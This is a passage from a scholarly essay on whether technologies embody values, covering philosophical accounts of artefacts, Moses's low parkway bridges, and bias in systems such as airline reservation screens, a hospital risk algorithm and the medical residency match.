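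Force is useful for judging recommenders. Nearly any video site makes it possible to watch misleading films, but a program that puts one at the top of the screen and plays it automatically makes people much more likely to watch it. Tollon's main example is less successful because it reintroduces the designers' aims. He argues that an AK-47 invites lethal violence more strongly than a small handgun, partly because its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible. The rifle's range and the kinds of action it makes possible, which Tollon also mentions, would support the same conclusion without reference to those aims.

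### Whether every misuse would count

Van de Poel objected that if intent were dropped, every possible misuse would count, and a bread knife would embody killing. Brey can reply that killing is not a central use of bread knives, since manufacturers stay in business by selling them to people who want to slice bread. This reply works for the knife, but less clearly for products with a common use that society does not accept. Suppose a firm sells a tracking app to worried parents, and most buyers use it to follow their partners in secret. That use is frequent and keeps the app on sale, but Brey also requires central uses to be accepted. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude the app's main harm, so it seems better to count frequent uses whether or not people approve of them.

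Klenk can reply that an affordance depends on how likely an action is in its circumstances. In a kitchen, a bread knife makes slicing bread much more likely but barely changes the likelihood of killing. In a prison, the same knife would raise that likelihood more, which is why prisons lock knives up. But the likelihood has to be compared with a baseline, and compared with having no knife, even a kitchen knife probably raises the chance of a stabbing a little. Using Tollon's idea of force, one can say that the knife affords killing only weakly. An artefact then has some values strongly and many others faintly. People who want a short list of embodied values will dislike this, but it fits the way societies restrict goods more tightly the more dangerous they are.

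### Robert Moses's low bridges

Philosophers have argued over these accounts for decades using the example of some bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses, New York's most powerful planner, drew up plans for the Southern State Parkway in 1925 to bring motorists to Jones Beach, his new public beach. In *The Power Broker*, his 1974 biography of Moses, Robert Caro wrote that Moses had ordered his engineers to build the bridges over the parkway too low for buses, to keep poor black and Puerto Rican visitors away. Caro's source was Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses. According to the passage quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, buses had to take local roads instead, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous".

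Langdon Winner made the bridges famous in his 1980 essay on the politics of artefacts. They suited his argument because bridges seem politically neutral. According to Miller, Winner held that particular artefacts can carry a value even when the general type does not. These bridges kept out bus passengers, which bridges in general do not do.

Two papers published in 1999 challenged the story. Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artifacts?*, argued that American parkways generally banned buses and other commercial vehicles, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off. Woolgar and Cooper also disputed the history, in a paper whose title counts the bridges among "urban legends". Many philosophers have since added a caveat when using the example. Heyndels notes that a merely possible case would refute the claim that artefacts can never embody values, so the argument against neutrality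 does not depend on what happened on Long Island.

The historian Thomas Campanella checked Caro's story about the bridges in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that the clearances on Moses's parkway were substantially lower.

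This is good evidence that Moses did not just follow the usual practice, but weaker evidence of why. A planner might build low bridges to save money, to suit the landscape, to make sure trucks never used the road, or to keep black families off a beach, and the height of the bridges fits all of these motives. The evidence for the last one is mainly Moses's known bigotry and Shapiro's recollection, which Caro published almost fifty years after Moses planned the road. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, takes Campanella's findings to show that Caro was probably right. Campanella is more guarded and describes the truth as complex.

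If designers' aims are required, the bridges embody racial exclusion only if Moses wanted it. Historians would have to establish whether he did or whether he only wanted to save concrete. Miller's test faces the same difficulty because it applies only if the low clearance has no other reasonable justification. This illustrates Klenk's first charge, since the ample evidence about the bridges does not settle the question that is supposed to determine their values.

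Suppose two such parkways, with bridges of the same height, led from similar cities to similar beaches. One planner wanted to keep black visitors away, and the other wanted cheap bridges and never thought about buses. A family without a car would have the same trouble getting to either beach, and engineers would have to do the same work to raise either set of bridges. It would be odd to say that only a family trying to reach the first beach has a complaint about the bridges.

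The first planner deserves a kind of blame that the second does not. It might be wrong to call the second planner's bridges racist, since that word often refers to an attitude, but they would still exclude people by race, and this is what the family has reason to object to. We should therefore judge Moses by what he wanted and his bridges by what they do. His motives are still useful as evidence, because a planner who set out to exclude people probably did so in more than one place.

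Judging the bridges by their effects also requires evidence, though much of the dispute has focused more on Moses's character. Brey's reasoning holds only if black New Yorkers relied on buses much more than white New Yorkers did, and if no other route was nearly as good. Shapiro's words suggest that the bridges made the bus journey longer, not impossible. If Joerges is right about the rule against buses, removing the bridges would not have let buses through while the rule was in force.

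Even then the bridges would have added something, because they are harder to change than a rule, which officials can repeal at a meeting. The planner Lee Koppelman, whom Winner quotes, believed that Moses had made sure buses "would never be able to use his goddamned parkways". Miller thinks this durability makes values in artefacts more than trivial. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after the 1920s, but the bridges remained, and a bus full of high-school students has since crashed into one of them.

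Brey's example qualifies Miller's point. The bridges stay low, but their racial effect lasts only as long as race predicts who travels by bus. That effect would disappear if every household had a car or if bus companies bought lower buses, and the bridges would then only obstruct tall vehicles.

### Whether "embedding" is the right picture

Other critics think all these accounts start from a misleading image, because "embedding" a value suggests that values are fixed things engineers can put into a machine. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue instead that technology and society produce each other, a view that scholars of science and technology call co-production.

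One of their reasons is that values change. Respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people extended it to require doctors to obtain informed consent before experimenting on patients. Technology can also change values. Tollon describes how courage in war used to involve both physical danger and hard moral choices. The operator of an armed drone, far from the battlefield, faces almost no physical danger but can still show moral courage by refusing an unlawful order. The drone has separated two things that soldiers used to regard as one, so asking whether its designers embedded courage in it is too simple.

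Johnson and Verdicchio's other reason is that biased outcomes often cannot be found in the machine. They discuss Lambrecht and Tucker's study of a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which a social network showed to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each advertising space, and young women cost more to reach because companies selling consumer products prize them as an audience. The auction rule and what other advertisers would pay were enough to produce this result without any instruction to prefer men.

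They also discuss Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming missiles. They ask whether the value of protecting Israeli lives would somehow leave the system if Hamas found a tactic that got its missiles through, even though nobody had changed the code. They conclude that people attribute values to a technology because of its effects and its relation to things they care about. They criticise Klenk on similar grounds, arguing that an affordance is a relation between a thing and its user and so cannot be embedded in the thing.

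The Iron Dome example does little damage to van de Poel's view, because he could say that the system still embodies the value but fails to realize it under the new conditions, as with the speed bump on the racing circuit. Johnson and Verdicchio's argument also depends partly on their definition of values as whatever people consider important, which places values in people from the start. Pitt similarly defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action, and Miller objects that this makes it impossible by definition for an object to contain one. If a value is instead something there is reason to regard as good, it remains open whether an object can contain one.

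The advertising example is stronger, because the same program would have treated women and men alike in a market where they cost the same to reach. But a thing can have a tendency that appears only in certain surroundings. Salt needs water to dissolve, yet solubility is a property of salt, because sand in the same glass does not dissolve. Similarly, the auction rule tends to show women fewer job advertisements wherever other advertisers pay more for women's attention. A program that reserved equal numbers of showings for women and men would not have that tendency in the same market. Field studies that follow one technology into several settings can help separate the technology's effects from the setting's.

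On this reading the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts have characteristics that lead people to attribute values to them, and Klenk writes that an affordance is not solely in the object or solely in the user. Johnson and Verdicchio's most useful point is practical: engineers who think a bias is inside the code will try to remove it by rewriting the code, when it might be easier to change the prices, the auction or the goals of the company that runs it.

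The table below shows how each account applies to the three main examples, assuming that the recommender regularly leads people into filter bubbles and that the bridges do keep buses off the parkway. Several entries extend an account to a case its author did not discuss.

| Account | Bread knife used to kill | Recommender that creates filter bubbles | Moses's bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (Pitt) | No value in the knife; the killer is responsible | No value in the program; people are responsible | No value in the bridges, whatever Moses wanted |
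| Intent required (van de Poel and Kroes) | Does not embody killing | Does not embody untruth, because nobody aimed at it | Embody racial exclusion only if Moses aimed at it |
| Recurring consequences (Brey) | Does not embody killing, which is a peripheral use | Embodies a disvalue if bubbles normally follow from its central uses | Embody racial exclusion as long as race predicts who travels by bus |
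| Affordances (Klenk, Tollon) | Affords killing very weakly in a kitchen, more strongly in a prison | Embodies a disvalue to the degree that it makes narrow viewing likelier | Embody exclusion to the degree that they make visits by bus less likely |
| Co-production (Johnson and Verdicchio) | People attribute values to the knife because of its effects | The disvalue arises from the code, the company and the users together | The exclusion arises from the bridges, the buses, the rules and racial inequality together |

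## Values that enter unnoticed during design

A company that wants to remove a bias from its program has to find out how the bias got in. Rewriting the code is little use if the bias came from a client's instructions or from the data. The usual way of classifying biases by origin still comes from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 study, *Bias in Computer Systems*. They examined 17 computer systems from fields that included banking, commerce, education, medicine and law, and grouped the biases into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals and exists before work on the system begins. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and from the ways designers deal with them. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when a system is used by people its designers did not plan for. The 17 cases can show that each kind of bias occurs, but not how common it is.

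The study was about unfairness, but Brey argues that other values enter systems in the same ways. For example, engineering methods that cannot provide adequate security lead to systematic breaches of privacy, and a program built on a simplified model of a task may limit what its users can choose to do. Even when an embedded value matches the designers' beliefs, they often did not intend to include it.

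Brey also distinguishes bias against a system's users from bias against the people whose information the system holds. People in the second group may never see the system, so they have little chance to notice the bias or complain about it.

### What designers take for granted

Preexisting bias can come from one influential person, such as a lender who distrusts an ethnic group and tells programmers to mark down applicants from the districts where that group lives. It can also come from attitudes that nearly everyone on a project shares. Brey's example is computer games that appeal more to boys than to girls because the society that produced them thinks of players as boys.

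In 1987, the psychologists Charles Huff and Joel Cooper asked some educators to design teaching software for boys, others for girls and others simply for "students". The programs for boys tended to be games, and those for girls tended to be learning tools. The programs for students looked much like the ones for boys. Nobody had asked the third group to favour boys, and its members may not have realised they were doing so.

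Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) point out in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* that preexisting bias mostly enters systems without conscious effort. They also report a complaint that research on fairness in machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. This may be partly because researchers can look for preexisting bias by running statistical tests on a data set, whereas to find technical bias they have to learn how the system works and what its users need from it.

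### A scheduler that puts short jobs first

Technical bias can arise even when designers have no prejudice and seem to be solving a purely engineering problem. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples comes from the 1960s, when many people shared a single computer through separate terminals and a program called a scheduler determined whose job ran next.

The obvious rule for scheduling jobs on a shared computer is first come, first served. Suppose one user starts a calculation that needs 100 seconds of computing, and just afterwards 20 others each send an editing command that needs half a second. Under this rule, all 20 wait at least 100 seconds to see a line of text change. If the editing commands go first, the calculation finishes only ten seconds later, and none of the 20 users waits more than ten seconds.

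Nobody knows in advance how long a job will take. Fernando Corbató and his colleagues at MIT described a way around this in 1962. In outline, each new job joins a first queue and runs for a short fixed time. If it hasn't finished by then, the scheduler moves it to a second queue, where it gets a longer turn but must wait until the first queue is empty. A job that still hasn't finished goes to a third queue, and so on. Short jobs therefore finish almost at once, even though the scheduler has no information about which jobs are short.

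If the first turn lasts one second and each later turn lasts twice as long as the last, a 100-second calculation runs for 63 seconds in the first six queues and finishes in the seventh. At every stage it waits behind all the jobs in earlier queues, including jobs that arrived long after it did. When new editing commands keep coming in, it may hardly run at all.

The rule puts heavy users, such as scientists running large calculations, at a disadvantage every time because their jobs are long. Corbató's team wanted quick responses and did not intend to hold anyone back, though they must have foreseen that long jobs would wait.

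The same code could be unfairly biased in one laboratory and harmless in another, depending on who shared the machine. If everyone edits text in the morning and runs a long calculation after lunch, they all gain and lose in turn. If one department does all the calculating, it bears the whole delay so that other departments can work comfortably.

Some heavy users beat the scheduler by stopping a job before it dropped into a slow queue and then restarting it, so that it went back to the front as if it were new. This helped only people who knew the trick and could divide their work into pieces. A scheduler that people can manipulate like this rewards technical cunning, which its designers did not intend either. Designers can reduce the problem by moving a job up again once it has waited for a certain time, though this slightly slows responses for everyone else.

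### Sabre, Apollo and the first screen

The rule that put heavy users at a disadvantage served nobody's private interest. The owners of the airline reservation systems of the 1980s, which looked like a similar case, had a good deal to gain. American travel agents booked flights mainly through Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, and Apollo, which belonged to United Airlines. An agent typed in what the customer wanted, and the system displayed a ranked list of flights. According to Friedman and Nissenbaum, each screen showed only two to five flights, and agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen.

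The small screen was a technical constraint that meant some flights would sell badly because they came up late. The ranking determined which airlines those flights belonged to, and the owners had strong views about it. Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Congress in the early 1980s that the competitive reason for building the system was to display American's own flights first and win business by doing so. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned ranking by airline.

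Critics then turned to a less obvious rule, which favoured journeys on a single airline. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a traveller who flies from Phoenix to New York with American Airlines and then on to London. The list placed American's flight to London above British Airways', although the traveller had to change planes and go through customs in either case. Foreign airlines regularly appeared lower on the list because they flew few or no routes inside the United States. US airlines without international flights were at the same disadvantage.

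The rule never mentioned American or United, and it had some merit, since a single airline can more easily look after a passenger who misses a connection. A programmer might have written it with only passengers in mind. But it also had much the same effect as the preference that regulators had just banned, so it would have suited an owner that wanted to keep its advantage.

A travel agent could not have told from the screen whether the owners meant to favour American, because even an alphabetical list would have put American near the top. The best evidence of intent is what the owners said, who gained, and what the owners did when somebody proposed a different ranking. A screen with room for fifty flights would have made the ranking matter less, but American would still have had a reason to put its own flights first. The owners therefore intended the advantage and the small screen made it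 larger, so investigators who blame only the screen understate the owners' responsibility.

Customers had the most reason to feel misled. They went to a travel agent for independent advice, and most did not know that an airline had arranged the list.

### Decisions about details

The owners of Sabre knew what they wanted from the ranking. Most design decisions get much less thought, and some involve values that nobody had in mind when the project began. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005), in *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming*, call these collateral values. They come up as designers work on particular features and are generally absent from the project's description.

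Flanagan and colleagues give the example of RAPUNSEL, an online game that teaches middle-school girls to program in Java by having them write code that makes their characters dance. The funding proposal set the main aim of addressing gender inequality in computing, but it did not determine how players should earn points, and any scoring rule would affect how the girls treated each other. If points came only from writing original code, a player would have a reason to keep her best work to herself. The team instead gave her several points whenever another player looked at her code, and many more when another player borrowed and used it. Flanagan and colleagues describe this rule as a way to motivate cooperation, though they do not report how much code the girls shared.

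The designers of RAPUNSEL noticed that the scoring rule involved a value and chose that value deliberately. A team that copied its scoring from an earlier game would have made the same kind of choice without noticing, and any resulting rivalry would be an unintended disvalue. So a collateral value can be intended or unintended, depending on whether anyone thinks about it. The 2008 chapter *Embodying Values in Technology* argues that system designers have a responsibility to consider such values alongside speed and reliability.

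Unintended values are especially easy to miss in defaults. A default is the setting that applies until somebody changes it, and designers have to choose one because every switch must start in some position. A programmer may pick the position that makes testing easier, or keep the one from the last version. Many users then never change it. The British government deliberately used a default to bring many more workers into pension schemes, and a default that a programmer chose for convenience could have just as strong an effect.

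### Judgements turned into categories

Computers need definite inputs, so designers often replace a judgement with a number or a fixed set of categories. Friedman and Nissenbaum count this as a source of technical bias. Their example is a program that advises defendants on whether to accept a plea bargain, built on the assumption that the law can be written as unambiguous rules. A human lawyer would also consider how the law might be interpreted in the particular case, so a defendant whose best hope lay in such an interpretation would get worse advice from the program.

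Some of the harms are much smaller. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) discusses Netflix's change from star ratings to asking viewers only whether they like a film. The new question is easier to answer, but a viewer who would have given one film five stars and another four now records the same answer for both. The system therefore has less information for finding films like her favourite. The change affects both how the system represents viewers and what it recommends to them.

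Categories do more harm when something serious depends on them. Brey cites Lucas Introna's argument that plagiarism-detection software draws an artificial line between plagiarists and everyone else. Suppose a university investigates every essay in which more than 20 per cent of the text matches other sources. Two students who score 19 and 21 per cent may have done almost the same thing, and a student who quotes a great deal and cites it badly may score higher than one who has disguised plagiarism well. The university probably wanted to save its teachers' time, and the software does that, but it also singles out students by how much of their text matches other sources rather than by whether they meant to deceive.

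Designers of machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones, face the same problem several times over. Dobbe and colleagues list four points at which technical bias can enter:

- *Measurement*: choosing a scale for the data, as Netflix did with its ratings.
- *Modelling*: choosing which features of a person to include and how complicated the model may be.
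- *Labels*: choosing the outcome that the model learns to predict.
- *Optimization*: choosing which errors matter most when adjusting the model.

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was largely about the last of these. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Simon and colleagues describe the two sides as having different ideas of fairness, and Dobbe and colleagues note inherent trade-offs between measures of fairness. Developers who adjust a model to do well on one of these measures have chosen one idea of fairness over another, even if they thought they were only improving the model's accuracy.

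### Health cost in place of health need

Designers often choose as a label some proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing they care about. To predict crime, for example, police forces use arrest records, because nobody has a record of every crime. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so the proxy may misrepresent some districts much more than others. Social media companies similarly use clicks and viewing time as a proxy for what people find worthwhile.

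The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to select the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that these tools assess about 200 million people a year. Companies keep the algorithms secret, so researchers usually have to study them from outside. In 2019, however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm with access to its inputs, scores and target, and to the patients' later medical records. They published the study as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

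The data came from a large teaching hospital and covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white ones from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from details such as age and sex, but not race, and from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

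The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital wanted to know who would benefit most from extra help, which is hard to find out because nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without it. Hospitals therefore assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, and the algorithm's makers used cost as a measure of sickness. The study tested only the use of cost to measure sickness, not the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

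Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. A count of illnesses depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

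Yet the algorithm was good at predicting costs, its official task. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. Anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have judged it fair.

The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, black patients randomly assigned to black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned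 to white doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill black patients were.

This bias does not fit neatly into one of Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories. The unequal spending existed before the algorithm, which makes it preexisting bias, but it entered the scores through the choice of label, which Dobbe and colleagues would call technical. Leaving out race did not prevent this. Lawyers and computer scientists also use "proxy" for data that reveals a person's race, such as a postcode, and a developer who looked only for proxies of that kind could have missed the problem with the label.

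The makers had sensible reasons for choosing cost. Insurance companies record it carefully, sicker people generally cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it compared the ten most widely used. The disparity could appear without anyone being prejudiced, or even careless by the industry's standards.

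### What happened when the target changed

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the racial gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The proportion of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The well-known 46.5 per cent figure is an ideal, because the simulation used information about how ill the patients turned out to be, which no hospital has when it selects patients.

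A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
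| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital whose main aim is to save money might regard the lower share of spending as a real loss, so choosing what to predict is partly a choice between values. Predicting avoidable cost may be a reasonable compromise, since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

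Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers mostly follow the ranking they are given. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme and could have corrected the scores, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

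The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. By its measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, without changing the data or the training process. The speed of this response is some evidence that the company had not wanted the disparity. It doesn't show that other companies would have done the same, since few of them had researchers bring them such results.

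Regulators responded quickly to the study. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and demanded that it show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2021, Obermeyer and several colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide that advises organizations to list their algorithms and compare what each one should predict with what it does predict. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule required health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Such a search might have found Optum's algorithm, which used age and sex, but its inputs alone would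 not have revealed the racial bias, which came from the target it was trained to predict.

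## Values that arise from the setting of use

Emergent bias depends on who uses a system and where, so nobody can find it before the system is in use. This makes it unlike the racial bias in the hospital algorithm, which someone could have found before any hospital used it. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe two ways emergent bias arises.

New knowledge may emerge that a system cannot incorporate. For example, if a program that advises doctors on treating AIDS cannot be updated with new discoveries, some patients get outdated treatment. Users may also differ from the people the designers had in mind. They may lack a skill, like bank customers who cannot read, or hold different values. A teaching game that rewards pupils for beating one another may work well in one school but put children at a disadvantage in another, where families teach them to cooperate. Nobody in these examples misuses or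 alters the system, and tests run when it was finished might have found nothing wrong.

### Features, people and circumstances

Emergent bias fits what Friedman and colleagues call the interactional position on technology. On this view, a technology's designed features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but how people use it depends on their goals. Friedman and colleagues reject both the idea that designers inscribe values into a device and the idea that a device merely transmits the social forces around it.

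A screwdriver turns screws well and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but it makes a poor ladle whatever its owner wants. Similarly, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold one another to account but makes it hard for them to keep their appointments private. They can still enter a doctor's visit as "busy", but that means working around the calendar's design.

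Friedman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city would develop under different land use and transport plans. Simulating walking requires a finer spatial scale than simulating car traffic, so a coarser version would leave residents who care about walkable streets without figures to support their case. The program's design therefore affects how well residents can take part in democratic decisions, but it cannot guarantee democracy, because a council may still ignore what they say.

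In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the philosopher Don Ihde (2008) uses the term "designer fallacy" for the mistaken belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He models the phrase on the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the mistake of taking a poem to mean whatever its author meant by it. Ihde also holds that technologies are "multistable", meaning that the same device can become different things in different settings. His examples include the typewriter and the telephone, which he says began as aids for people who were blind or hard of hearing.

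The telephone is a doubtful example of an invention whose use departed from its inventor's intent. Alexander Graham Bell taught deaf pupils, but he patented it in 1876 as an improvement in telegraphy. People also retell stories about inventions that surprised their inventors, and seldom mention devices such as pacemakers that doctors use as their makers planned. Because of this bias, such examples show that designers can be wrong about how a technology will be used, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

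The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the term mediation for the way a technology in use shapes what people do and how they perceive the world. An ultrasound scan, for example, makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who only wanted to see their child then find themselves thinking about disease and about whether to continue the pregnancy. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) argues that designers cannot simply inscribe morality into an artefact, because mediation also depends on how users interpret the artefact and on effects that emerge from the technology itself.

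He illustrates the emergent effects with revolving doors. Architects wanted to let people into buildings while keeping draughts out, and the doors do both. They also keep out people in wheelchairs, even though everybody uses them as intended. This case exposes a gap in the interactional position as Friedman and colleagues word it. Users' goals do not explain who gets in, since a person in a wheelchair has the same goal as everyone else. The explanation also has to include users' bodies, skills and surroundings. The ultrasound scan shows that a technology can also change the goals people bring to it.

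Verbeek argues that designers should try to anticipate even the effects that emerge in use, because technologies always influence what people do. Such effects may be quite predictable. An architect who pictured a wheelchair user at a revolving door, for example, would immediately see that the person could not get through.

The interactional position is perhaps too easy to accept, because one can attribute any outcome to a mixture of features, people and circumstances. It is informative only when it identifies which feature matters in which setting, which is easier with a system whose rules anyone can work through by hand.

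### Who makes the offers in the residency match

New American doctors train as residents in hospitals, and most get their jobs through a clearinghouse now called the National Resident Matching Program. Applicants rank the hospital programmes that have interviewed them, the programmes rank the applicants, and an algorithm uses the rankings to assign jobs. Before the clearinghouse existed, hospitals competed by making offers earlier and earlier. The economist Alvin Roth writes in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* (2003) that by the 1940s they often appointed students at the start of the third year of medical school. When the schools enforced a common date, hospitals instead gave students less time to accept offers, and by 1949 they rejected even a 12-hour deadline as too long.

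A clearinghouse needs a rule for cases where preferences conflict. Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate this with a 1981 example from Williams and colleagues. In the version below, two hospitals each have one job to fill, and their preferences are the opposite of the two students' preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | North Hospital | South Hospital |
| Ben | South Hospital | North Hospital |
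| North Hospital | Ben | Ann |
| South Hospital | Ann | Ben |

Suppose the hospitals make the offers. North offers its job to Ben and South offers its job to Ann. Neither student has a better offer, so both accept. The hospitals get their first choices and the students get their second.

Now suppose the students apply instead. Ann applies to North and Ben to South. Neither hospital has a better applicant, so each takes the one it has. This time the students get their first choices and the hospitals get their second.

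Both results are stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. In the first, Ann prefers North, but North prefers Ben. In the second, North prefers Ben, but Ben prefers South. Stability matters because a pair who would rather have each other have a reason to make a private deal outside the clearinghouse. It does not determine which result is fairer, so the choice of who makes the offers decides who benefits.

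For more than forty years, the match worked as if the hospitals made the offers, so Friedman and Nissenbaum judged it biased against students. They classified the bias as preexisting and thought it probably came from society's general tendency to favour institutions over individuals.

Roth's history makes that explanation doubtful. The organisers first planned a different rule, apparently to give students the advantage. Each hospital would put its most preferred students, as many as it had places, into a top group, the next most preferred into a second group, and so on. The procedure would match hospitals first with top-group students who had ranked them first, then with second-group students who had ranked them first, and only then with top-group students who had ranked them second.

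A student might rank a famous hospital first, without much hope, and a good local one second. Even if the local hospital put her in its top group, by the time the procedure considered that pairing, the hospital might have filled its places with students it liked less who had ranked it first. She could end up far down her list as a penalty for ranking the famous hospital first. Hardy Hendren, a student at Harvard Medical School, formed a committee to object, and the organisers adopted a procedure from Boston that removed the penalty and was equivalent to having the hospitals make the offers.

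Students had campaigned for the rule that later critics attacked as biased against students. It did favour hospitals compared with a version in which students applied, but the alternative in 1951 could leave students worse off for stating their true first choice. Several British regions later adopted schemes much like the rejected one, all of which failed as doctors and hospitals learned to get round them.

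### What the redesign changed

In the mid-1990s, the American Medical Student Association, Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group and others demanded a change. Many students believed they could do better by misstating their preferences. The NRMP commissioned Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one, and he worked with Elliott Peranson, whose company specialised in such matching. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), Roth and Peranson compare the work to building a suspension bridge, where elegant physics gives the shape of the cables but engineers must also deal with soil, wind and metal fatigue.

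In the new algorithm, applicants in effect make the offers. Each applies first to the programme at the top of her list. The programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen so far, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, including any it had kept earlier. Rejected applicants then apply to the next programme on their lists. The process ends when nobody has another application to make.

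In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) ran the new algorithm on the real lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Fewer than one applicant in 1,000 would have received a different job, which is at most about two dozen of the somewhat more than 20,000 applicants each year. About 0.5 per cent of the programmes would have had a different result. Most of the affected applicants did better under the new algorithm, but a few did worse, partly because some second-year jobs require a matching first-year job, so an applicant who moves up to one may take a first-year place from somebody else.

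The number is surprisingly small, given that the rule changed everybody's job in the example of Ann and Ben. One reason is that real preferences tend to agree. If all hospitals ranked the students alike and all students ranked the hospitals alike, there would be only one stable result, whoever made the offers. Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which preferences did not agree at all and found a more important reason, which is that applicants can interview for only a small share of the jobs. In a market with more than 10,000 jobs where each applicant could interview for only 15, changing who made the offers gave fewer than 0.1 per cent of applicants a different job. In a market of about 100 jobs with lists of no more than ten, the figure was about 2 per cent. If everyone could interview everywhere, the share would grow as the market grew.

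The effect was also tiny in the simulations, where applicants had no reason to adjust their lists. This answers the objection that the real lists might conceal a larger bias because students had already adjusted them to suit the old algorithm. The NRMP had defended that algorithm and might have welcomed a small effect, but the simulations were not part of the study it had commissioned.

The old algorithm therefore tended to favour hospitals, but the cost of interviewing kept it from doing much harm. A change in the setting could have made this tendency matter more, even if the program stayed the same. If applicants could do many more interviews by video, for example, the choice of algorithm might affect a larger share of them.

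The NRMP's board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in 1998. Those two dozen people were only part of the case for the change. In a simple market where applicants make the offers, no applicant can gain by submitting a false list, so students can safely be honest. This theorem does not hold strictly for the real match, which has couples and linked jobs, but Roth and Peranson found that opportunities to gain this way were extremely rare under either algorithm.

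### Couples and rural hospitals

The second charge was that the match treated couples unfairly. Until 1983, couples could not rank pairs of jobs. They named one partner as the leading member, and the algorithm placed that person without regard to the other. It then searched for a job for the second partner in the same area.

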